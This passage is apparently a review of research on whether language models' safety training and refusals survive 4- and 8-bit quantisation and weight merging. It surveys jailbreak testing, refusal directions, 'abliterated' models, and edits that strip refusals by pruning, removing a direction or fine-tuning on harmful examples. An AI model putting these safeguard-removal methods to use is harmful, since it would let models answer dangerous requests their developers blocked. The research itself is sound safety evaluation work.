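# Does safety training survive quantisation and model merging?

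## How quantisation and merging change a model, and how its safety is tested

Quantisation and model merging both change a language model after its developer has finished training it. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Merging combines the numbers of several models into one new model. Anyone who can download a model can do either, and many developers of downloadable ("open-weight") models train them to refuse harmful requests before release. This raises the questions of whether the changed model (the child) still refuses what the original (its parent) refused, and whether jailbreaks that worked on the parent still work on the child. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

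A quantised or merged model may refuse every plainly worded harmful request but still comply with an old jailbreak. Conversely, rounding may remove some refusals but also disable a jailbreak that depended on the original model's exact weights.

Those numbers are the model's weights. There are billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result on, until the last one yields a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict very large amounts of text, and the pretrained model will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Safety fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training, in which developers show the model harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers, or reward it for refusing. This training adjusts the same weights and adds no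 separate filter to the file that people download. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation, computed from the same weights as every other answer, and anything that changes the weights can affect it.

### Why people compress and merge models

People quantise models mostly to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes a high-end graphics card, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that llama.cpp, the program that brought language models to home computers in March 2023, began as one evening's attempt to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook.

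Quantised models are now a large part of what people share. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a February 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They kept the 66,909 models that were at least six months old, were at least about 300 megabytes, and had at least two likes. Quantised versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked 80%, or about 29% of the two groups together. The sample includes image and speech models, and Wu and colleagues identified quantised models by their names and tags, so they missed any that were unlabelled. The gap between the groups almost vanishes when they rank models by downloads. They guess that people download the quantised version to use it but like the original, which seems right.

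Download records also indicate that many users of a safety-trained model never use the version its developer tested. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It found a fivefold rise in quantisation and a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Two of the ten most-downloaded models created in the last year of the data were 4-bit versions of small Llama and Qwen chat models.

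People merge models for a different reason, which is to make new models from the many fine-tuned ones on public sites without needing the data used to train them. The textbook-style survey *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model to make one that can code in Japanese. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relations among 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found merges "considerably more rare" than fine-tunes, adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and quantisations. *When Skills Meet Safety*, by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), mentions tens of thousands of merges on public sites but cites no count.

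Laufer and colleagues also found that people seldom build new models from quantised ones. One IBM model in their data had eighteen models derived directly from it, thirteen of them quantisations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had further models derived from them. Quantisation is usually the last change made to a model before someone runs it. A merged model can descend from a long line of earlier models, and some safety training may be lost at each step.

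### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Suppose that the weights in some part of a model lie between −0.70 and 0.80. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The simplest scheme spreads these evenly from the lowest weight to the highest, which leaves 15 gaps, so the step between neighbouring values is

step = (0.80 − (−0.70)) / 15 = 0.10

The 4-bit grid runs from −0.70 to 0.80 in steps of 0.10, and every weight moves to the nearest point on it. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.20. With 8 bits there are 256 values and 255 gaps, so the step shrinks to about 0.0059, which is 17 times smaller, and the same weight becomes 0.235. The largest possible error is half a step, which is 0.05 with 4 bits and 0.003 with 8. Because of this difference, a reader can infer little from the word "quantised" alone about how far a model has moved.

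A single extreme weight can make the grid too coarse for the other weights that share it. If the highest weight were 3.00 instead of 0.80, the 4-bit step would grow to about 0.25, and 0.234 would be rounded to 0.287. Software therefore splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own grid, which takes some extra storage for each grid's position and step. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) describe a typical 4-bit set-up in *Jagged Robustness*, with groups of 128 weights and a grid that runs from each group's minimum to its maximum. They rounded the weights in every linear layer except the last, which turns the model's internal state into words.

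The number in a format's name is usually its number of bits. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, the usual precision of a released model, and both count as full precision here. INT8 and INT4 use 8 and 4 bits, and their values are evenly spaced. NF4 also uses 4 bits, which gives 16 values, but it spaces them more closely around zero, where most weights lie, than towards the ends.

Post-training quantisation can be applied to a finished model in minutes, with no further training. GPTQ and AWQ are its two best-known refinements. Both first run a small sample of text through the model to see what inputs the weights receive. They then try to keep each layer's output close to the original, which matters more than keeping each weight close to its original value.

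GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and shifts the ones still to come so that they make up for the errors so far. Take two weights, 0.234 and 0.328, that always multiply the same input. Their combined effect is 0.562. Plain rounding on the grid above gives 0.20 and 0.30, which is 0.062 too little. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.20, carry the missing 0.034 over to the second, and round 0.362 to 0.40. The total is now 0.60, and the error has dropped to 0.038. (In a real layer the inputs are only partly correlated, and the method works out how much to carry over from the sample text.)

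An error in a weight does more damage if the input to that weight tends to be large, so AWQ scales up the weights with large inputs before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. For example, doubling a weight of 0.234 gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.50. Because the input is halved, the rounded weight has the same effect as 0.25 would with the full input, so the error is 0.016. Rounding 0.234 directly to 0.20 would have left an error of 0.034.

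The sample for either method is usually ordinary text, so a weight that matters mainly when the model refuses a request may get no particular protection.

Quantisation-aware training takes much more computation than post-training quantisation, because the model goes on training while software simulates the rounding. Each prediction uses rounded weights, but each correction goes to a full-precision copy, whose weights gradually settle at values where rounding does little harm. Because the model is learning from data, its behaviour can also change in ways unrelated to rounding. Papers do not always label quantisation methods reliably. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) presents AWQ as an example of quantisation-aware training, but AWQ looks at inputs and never trains the model, so its results belong with post-training quantisation. Agnihotri and colleagues compare "AWQ",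 "INT4" and "INT8", although AWQ is a method and the other two are formats, and AWQ normally stores its weights in 4 bits as well.

People who quantise a model commonly check it with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Ordinary text contains few refusals, so a model could stop refusing many harmful requests before its perplexity changed.

### Adding and averaging weights

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one model, without more training, that costs no more to run than any single one of them. Most methods start from a shared model, the backbone or base, from which people have fine-tuned several others. Subtracting the base's weights from those of a fine-tuned model leaves the task vector, a list of how far fine-tuning moved each weight. A merge adds task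 vectors back to the base:

merged weights = base weights + the sum of (merge coefficient × task vector)

In symbols, θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base is a task vector and the merge coefficient λᵢ sets how much of it is added. Here is the sum for a toy model with two weights, which one person has fine-tuned for mathematics and another for coding.

| | First weight | Second weight |
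|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Mathematics model | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Coding model | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Coding task vector | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 0.525 | −0.19 |
| Merged, both coefficients 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.18 |

The formula as it stands is called task arithmetic. Linear averaging takes the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights, and for this toy model it also gives 0.525 and −0.19. The results match because the base weights cancel out of the formula whenever the coefficients add up to 1, leaving a weighted average.

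For both weights in the table, one task vector increases the weight and the other decreases it. Much of the work on merging is about such interference. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, decides for every weight whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the table the increases are larger for both weights, so TIES with a coefficient of 1.0 (leaving out the discarding step) gives merged weights of 0.58 and −0.14. DARE deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate, for example doubling the remaining changes if it deletes half.

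A merging coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the merging method. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merges up to twelve public fine-tunes of the same Llama or Qwen model. It uses a coefficient of 1.0 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES, and sets TIES to keep only the largest tenth of the changes.

Why should adding up weights produce a working model at all? Song and Zheng's answer turns on the shared backbone. The units inside a layer have no natural order, and one can shuffle them, with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will have their units in unrelated orders, and an average of the two mixes up unrelated things. Models fine-tuned from one backbone inherit its order. They also lie close together, which matters because of a bound that Song and Zheng quote from standard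 analysis. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two parents, the loss (the error on some task) of their even average exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most

(L / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents. A short distance guarantees a small penalty.

If the loss measures error on mathematics problems, the bound gives no assurance about refusals. The loss could instead measure failures to refuse, but the bound starts from the mean of the two parents' losses, which is already high if one parent often fails to refuse.

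The choice of parent models therefore matters at least as much as the merging method, and experiments called "merging" cover two quite different situations.

In one case, someone adds skills to a safety-trained base model. The base enters the merging formula in full, including the changes from safety fine-tuning, and the question is whether the added task vectors disturb those changes. Ma and colleagues study this case. A skill's task vector records everything that fine-tuning for that skill changed, so if that fine-tuning weakened refusal, the vector includes that effect too.

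In the other case, somebody averages a safety-trained model with one that never had safety training, which dilutes the safety training itself. Suppose a weight was 0.40 after pretraining, safety fine-tuning moved it to 0.50, and a separate fine-tuning run with no safety data moved it to 0.36. The even average is 0.43, which contains half of the safety shift (+0.05) and half of the other shift (−0.02). If the safety-trained parent has a share α of the average, called the merge ratio, then a fraction α of its shift survives in every weight. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether a model with half the shift refuses half as often, nearly always or hardly ever.

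Developers can have good reasons to make such a mixture, since safety and chat training can make a model's answers more alike. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combines Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 base models with their own chat versions by stacking layers of one on layers of the other. This method involves no averaging, so neither the formula nor a merge ratio applies.

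### Tests of refusal and tests of jailbreaks

A fixed-prompt test gives a model a set list of harmful requests and measures the share it fulfils. When the requests are plainly worded, this share is called the harmful-compliance rate. Ma and colleagues use 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for such tests. Giving parent and child the same list shows whether the child still refuses what its parent refused, as long as nothing else differs. Small differences are easy to miss, so Ma and colleagues hold constant the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, the template that marks who is speaking, and the rule for picking each next word.

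An adaptive attack tailors its input to the model under test and keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of budget. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, the most frequently mentioned examples, are automated searches for jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a jailbreak. Ma and colleagues, like many others, also use the term for requests without a jailbreak, so figures from different papers are easy to confuse. A rate can be low because the model is robust or because the search was short.

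The natural way to test whether a child model fails where its parent failed is a transferred attack, a jailbreak found on one model and tried unchanged on another. Belkhiter and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B, an older chat model, and tried the ones they found on its AWQ and GPTQ versions. They also searched for jailbreaks directly on the AWQ version. If an old jailbreak stops working on the child, this shows only that the child resists that jailbreak, and an attacker who can download the child can still search it for new ones.

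Adaptive searches are slow, and the samples tend to be small. Ma and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests per model, and Belkhiter and colleagues' collection has 56 questions (seven topics at eight levels of harm). If a model's true rate is 30%, a test with 50 requests will commonly give a result between about 17% and 43% by chance. With 400 requests, the range narrows to roughly 25% to 35%. A change of five points after quantisation could easily be noise in the smaller test. Running the same requests on parent and child helps, because one can then compare the two models request by request.

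A safety test also needs a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. Belkhiter and colleagues distinguish three kinds. People are the most accurate, but they are slow and disagree with one another. A keyword rule looks for stock phrases of refusal such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as compliance, which takes very little computation but misjudges many answers. Another language model or a trained classifier can handle thousands of answers but has its own biases. Some model judges also sort answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, so the rate of harmful answers depends on whether the tester counts partial refusals as harmful.

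Ma and colleagues checked their classifiers against 100 answers they had labelled by hand, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. HarmBench's own classifier scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used safety classifier, scored 0.42 and flagged far too many answers, with rates 10 to 40 points above those from HarmBench's classifier. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only if both classifiers label the answer unsafe, a rule that scored 0.66. A hundred answers is a small sample, but the scores differ enough that rates from different judges should not be compared with each other.

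Damaged models are especially hard to judge. Heavy quantisation or a bad merge can leave a model producing repetitive nonsense, which a keyword rule will score as harmful compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. A broken model may also refuse everything and look very safe. Ma and colleagues address this by reporting a capability score next to every safety score, so readers can see when a model is safe only because it no longer works.

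## Why safety training might or might not survive changed weights

Research on how models produce refusals suggests that small changes to the weights could easily break this behaviour. Yet when one group randomly changed all of a model's weights, the model kept refusing until the changes were large. Both results can be true because changes in a particular direction do far more damage than random ones.

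### Refusal depends on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety fine-tuning mostly changes how an answer begins. When they gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave base models, which had only been pretrained, a refusal opening to continue. The most effective opening reduced the harmful-compliance rate from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Pretraining text contains many apologies that lead to refusals, so safety training can get good results by teaching a model little more than the opening.

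To test whether developers' training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), along the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the start of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and the rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the given part got longer. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example answers don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. A model that learns by reward to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training hardly ever penalises what would come after one.

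Changing a model's weights can affect its safety because a small shift in the probabilities for one early token can change the whole answer. Qi and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training updates, and the predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

How shallow the training is depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. The average was 3.3 after DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 9.0 when the same kind of training followed a staged order. Models also seem to recognise harm that they don't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of this recognition get clearer as a harmful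 answer gets longer, although they appear mainly when one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Rounding the weights could therefore impair a model's choice of opening but leave its recognition of harm intact.

### A few weights and roughly one direction

Refusal also seems to rely on a small share of the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers. They identified about 3% of the weights as mattering only for refusals. Removing these raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled from 0 to over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on six standard language tasks.

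Rounding is much milder than setting the critical 3% of weights to zero. It moves every weight by at most half a rounding step, and zeroes only those that were already close to zero. Those weights will seldom be among the critical ones, because both scores Wei and colleagues used to rank weights multiply by the weight's size. The result is more worrying for merging. When Wei and colleagues froze the critical weights and fine-tuned the rest, refusals survived only minor changes, perhaps because fine-tuning had found a way to bypass the frozen weights. A merge could also bypass the critical weights without changing them.

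A third line of evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers pass on while it reads a request. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each model had one direction in this space that largely controlled whether it refused. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply when the researchers erased this direction from the activations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Public sites now host "abliterated" models, which have had the refusal direction removed from their weights.

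Later work found that more than one direction is involved in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear, and found that they pointed different ways. Pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, so the paper concludes that the different kinds of refusal share a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two other findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappears while the model still represents the request as harmful. Refusal therefore has some redundancy, but someone who knows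 what to look for can still disable most refusals with a small change to the weights.

### Small changes can vanish in rounding

Rounding might also undo safety training while the rest of the model still works well. If safety fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.21 to 0.23, both values would round to 0.20 on the 4-bit grid from the previous section, which has a step of 0.10. The quantised model would then have the same weight as it would have had without the training. But if fine-tuning moved another weight from 0.24 to 0.26, they would round to 0.20 and 0.30, and rounding would increase the change from 0.02 to 0.10.

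These two effects balance out across many weights. Suppose five weights are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, and training adds 0.02 to each. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 cancels four of the changes and turns the other into 0.10. The total change is still 0.10, but it now comes from one weight instead of five. Whether the training still works depends on how much the exact pattern of changes mattered.

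In one well-known experiment, quantisation reversed much of the effect of unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular texts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied six unlearning methods to models that had memorised either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantised the results. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect the model's other abilities. At full precision, models unlearned with these four methods kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but after 4-bit rounding they kept 83%. The table shows the results for one of these four methods on the novels.

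| | Score for reciting the novels | Score for related knowledge it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Original model, 4 bits | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 33.7 |
| After unlearning, 8 bits | 12.4 | 35.1 |
| After unlearning, 4 bits | 75.6 | 51.3 |

The unlearning held at 8 bits, but at 4 bits both scores returned to roughly the original model's 4-bit levels. Ordinary rounding damage doesn't explain the rise in the right-hand column, since it would have lowered that score. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding on the news articles, possibly because their sample text was unrelated to the material to be forgotten.

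Zhang and colleagues attribute unlearning's failure to survive quantisation to how little it changes the weights. To avoid harming the model, unlearning uses small training steps, with learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. They tested this explanation by unlearning with larger steps, confined to the most relevant parts of the model. With one method, this cut the recitation score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0. The larger steps also harmed the model, and in one case its score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision.

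Safety fine-tuning closely resembles unlearning in one respect, because it suppresses answers that the model could still give, just as unlearning suppresses knowledge that the model still has. But most of a chat model's fine-tuning must survive 4-bit rounding, since people use 4-bit chat models every day. Developers usually teach chat and refusal in the same stage of training, so erasing all of it would also remove the model's ability to hold a conversation. The erasure argument is strongest for a small safety patch that a developer adds at the end with tiny training steps, where it seems a serious worry. It applies equally to small edits that remove safety, which rounding might partly undo.

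### Random changes and the safety basin

The main evidence for robustness comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four safety-trained models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Vicuna 7B v1.5) and moved all the weights of each one in a random direction:

changed weights = original weights + α × random direction

They scaled the random direction so that its norm in each layer equalled the norm of that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, the random change is therefore a tenth of the size of the weights. They measured the harmful-compliance rate on 80 requests at about twenty values of α between −0.5 and 0.5.

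All four models stayed about as safe as the original for small values of α, then abruptly became unsafe. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Accuracy on exam questions instead changed gradually with α, in ways that varied by subject.

The judge was a keyword rule, which counts nonsense as compliance, and at α = 0.5 the Llama 2 model produced nonsense. But the model remained fluent up to about 0.4, and at α = −0.25 it wrote a coherent answer to a request that the original model refused, although at +0.25 it still refused. The basin had the same shape with a model judge (Llama Guard 2) and with a second set of requests. So the edges of the basin are real, but the rates furthest from the original weights reflect broken models as much as unsafe ones.

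Peng and colleagues also measured safety along the straight line between the weights of the Llama 2 7B base model and its chat version, as in a merge of the two. Safety stayed flat near the chat end. This partly answers the question left open by the averaging example in the previous section. A model that keeps somewhat less than its full safety shift may refuse just as often as before. However, the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the keyword rule made the base end look safer than it was. When given the chat model's template, the base model often repeated the standing instructions, and the rule counted their wording as a refusal.

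To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over the random changes:

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), for α between −0.5 and 0.5, using only points where S(α) < S_max

Here S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with, and S_max is 100. Each score is a mean over three random directions. Llama 3 8B scored 90.4, Llama 2 7B 85.3 and Mistral 7B v0.2 82.0. Llama 3 has no default system prompt, so it was tested with Llama 2's. Vicuna scored lowest, with 77.4 in one of the paper's tables and 73.3 in another.

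VISAGE is a limited measure of tolerance to rounding. Its formula leaves out every point where the model has failed completely, so it measures the depth of the safety basin but hardly its width. A model that refuses every harmful request up to α = 0.1 and complies with every one beyond that would score 100, the same as a model that switches at α = 0.3. The system prompt also affects the score more than the choice of model does. Removing it lowered the score of an older version of Mistral 7B from 74.1 to 20.8, so a model and a modified version of it could score very differently just because they were tested with different system prompts.

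The basin's width is the more useful property here. Peng and colleagues report one comparison of widths, in which the 13B chat version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7B version. If that holds generally, larger models should tolerate coarser rounding.

More recent models have basins too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report VISAGE scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 67.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. They adjusted the range of α for each model, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples lowered the scores to 57.0 and 52.8. A fine-tuned parent can therefore start with less margin than the original release, even if nobody meant to weaken it. Some training methods, however, preserve or widen the basin.

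Part of the basin's flatness probably arises because Peng and colleagues always took the most likely next token when generating answers. Suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.95 and otherwise complies. If a change in the weights cuts the probability of refusal to 0.60, a test that always takes the likelier opening still records a refusal. At 0.49 the answer flips. The measured refusal rate therefore stays flat and then drops suddenly, even though the probability of refusal was falling all along. Most chat software samples answers at random, so its users would have seen compliance rise from 5% to 40% before the drop. Shallow safety training is therefore quite compatible with a flat basin, and a clean result on this kind of test does not prove that nothing has changed.

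### Random and directed changes

A model's safety training can survive a random change to all its weights and yet fail after a small edit, mostly because a random change lies almost entirely outside the directions that matter for refusal. In a space with n dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any direction chosen in advance. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. Even if a thousand separate directions mattered for refusal, a random step would typically have only about 0.04% of its length along them combined. A far smaller change can remove refusal if it is aimed along those directions. These figures are only a rough guide, because large random changes also damage a model in ways unrelated to these directions.

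Ma and colleagues provide a clean example of a directed change. As a control for SkillSafe-Bench, their benchmark for merged models, they compared Qwen2.5 7B with an abliterated version, which somebody had already modified to remove its refusals. They identified the main direction in which the weights of each layer differed and removed it from the original. The harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64, which is unsurprising given where the direction came from. But accuracy barely changed, going from 0.80 to 0.79 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.74 to 0.73 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Somebody who checked this model only on mathematics and general knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

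The experiments suggesting that safety training is fragile also all used directed changes. Wei and colleagues selected the weights that mattered for refusal, Arditi and colleagues selected the direction that mattered for it, and Qi and colleagues trained the model on harmful answers. Whether refusal survives quantisation or merging therefore depends on how large the change to the weights is and whether anything directs that change at refusal.

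### Predictions for rounding and merging

Rounding error can be compared directly with Peng and colleagues' α. Suppose the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve centred on zero. The lowest and highest will usually be about 5.2 standard deviations apart. Rounding to 4 bits divides that range into 15 steps of about 0.35 standard deviations each. The typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, or 0.10 standard deviations, so the whole change is about a tenth of the size of the weights, equivalent to α = 0.10. With 8 bits, the equivalent α is about 0.006.

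Quantising to 8 bits changes the weights by far less than the 0.05 between neighbouring points in Peng and colleagues' experiment, and the 8-bit grid is fine enough to preserve most small updates. It should therefore have almost no effect on refusals.

At 4 bits the prediction is less reassuring. An α of 0.10 is less than half the distance at which the Llama 2 model complied in the example above, so a well-trained model should keep most of its refusals. Small models, models with weak safety training and models that somebody has already fine-tuned can tolerate less change, and requests that the parent only just refused should be the first that the quantised model answers. Rounding is also not perfectly random, because GPTQ and AWQ best preserve the computations that their sample text uses, and refusal may not be among them. Results at 4 bits should therefore vary by model and method, with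 a small average loss of refusals.

Merges need a separate argument because a task vector is never random. But Ma and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary skills hardly overlap with the directions that control refusal, so adding one to a model with strong safety training should do little harm at ordinary coefficients. The risk grows with the coefficient and the number of vectors, and it is greater if the fine-tuning itself weakened refusals. Bach and colleagues give a reason to expect some weakening. They found that the harmless examples that required the largest corrections moved a model's predictions back towards those of the pretrained model.

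An "uncensored" model has been fine-tuned or edited to stop refusing. Its task vector directly reduces refusal, so merging it in should raise harmful compliance, steadily or abruptly, as the coefficient increases, while capability scores should change little.

### Danger recognition at different precisions

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) looked inside models that had not yet begun to answer, which allows a first check of the predictions for rounding. They used a technique that lists the words a model is closest to producing at each layer. They counted words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" in these lists for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. From the counts, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request yields more such words than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect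 separation. The table gives this probability for six models at three precisions.

| Model | BF16 | INT8 | NF4 (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3 4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 |

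This fits the predictions well. Almost nothing changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the larger safety-trained models kept their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the smallest model lost some of it. That loss did not affect what the model wrote, and none of the six models fulfilled more harmful requests at 4 bits than at full precision.

Prosvirnin and colleagues are more pessimistic. At 4 bits, three of the Qwen models became somewhat more likely to use words such as "sure" and "provide" for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Prosvirnin and colleagues call growing compliance the main vulnerability of quantised models, but their behavioural results don't support that conclusion. They acknowledge that polite refusals use some of the same words, so the shift may reflect a change in how the models refuse.

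They also suggest that 4-bit rounding partly erased the edit that had removed refusal from the abliterated model. In that case, the erasure argument would work in reverse, with rounding restoring some refusal. The separation between harmful and harmless requests rose from 0.593 to 0.679, but only because safety-related words became rarer still for harmless requests. For harmful requests, these words fell from 18.5 to 15.2 per request, compared with an average of 442 for the unedited Qwen3 4B at full precision. The share of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of about nine requests, which could easily be chance. They conclude that refusals came back, but their results table shows none at either precision.

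## Safety test results for the same model at different weight precisions

Since 2024, several groups have put the same harmful requests to a model at several precisions. Rounding to 8 bits has usually changed little, while rounding to 2 bits has often done clear damage. At 4 bits, the results range from slightly fewer harmful answers to the loss of most refusals. Some of that spread is real, but much of it comes from how the researchers quantised and tested the models.

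### Early tests

The first version of *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, April 2024) reported that quantisation significantly reduces resistance to jailbreaks. By September, the paper instead described quantisation's effects as "variable".

A repost of the paper's first version on the technology site HackerNoon lists Llama 2, Mistral and MPT-7B as the original models. The September version adds Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and reports quantisation results for the three Llama models. The quantised files were in GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads. GPT-4o searched for jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests and judged the answers, so the figures below are attack success rates.

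| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |

The Llama 2 row would still support the first version's conclusion. The two newer models did better at 8 and 4 bits than at full precision, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that moderate quantisation might make models more robust. But with only 50 requests, two mid-range rates must differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 8 and 4 bits, only Llama 3.1's falls of 26 and 22 points are that large. The increases at 2 bits are all large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

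Rounding is unlikely to explain even the Llama 3.1 result. The 4-bit version has much larger rounding errors than the 8-bit version, so it should have gained more if those errors protected the model, but it gained slightly less. Some other difference between the GGUF set-up and the original one, such as the chat template, seems a more likely cause.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reached a milder conclusion using DecodingTrust, a broad benchmark of trustworthiness. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), the 2024 study found that quantisation was generally safer than pruning, which deletes weights, and that Llama 2 models kept or even improved their fairness at 4 bits or more. This was useful early evidence, but fairness scores on Llama 2 are a poor guide to whether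 a current model keeps refusing harmful requests.

### The data used during quantisation

Some methods train a model on example conversations while or after compressing it, and the content of those conversations can matter far more for safety than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. AQLM stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned tables, then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT applies quantisation-aware training to the whole model. QLoRA trains a small adapter on top of an already quantised model.

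Each method used ten example conversations. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates on AdvBench, a public set of plainly worded harmful requests, when all ten conversations were harmless.

| | Llama 2, 8 bits | Llama 2, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
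| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

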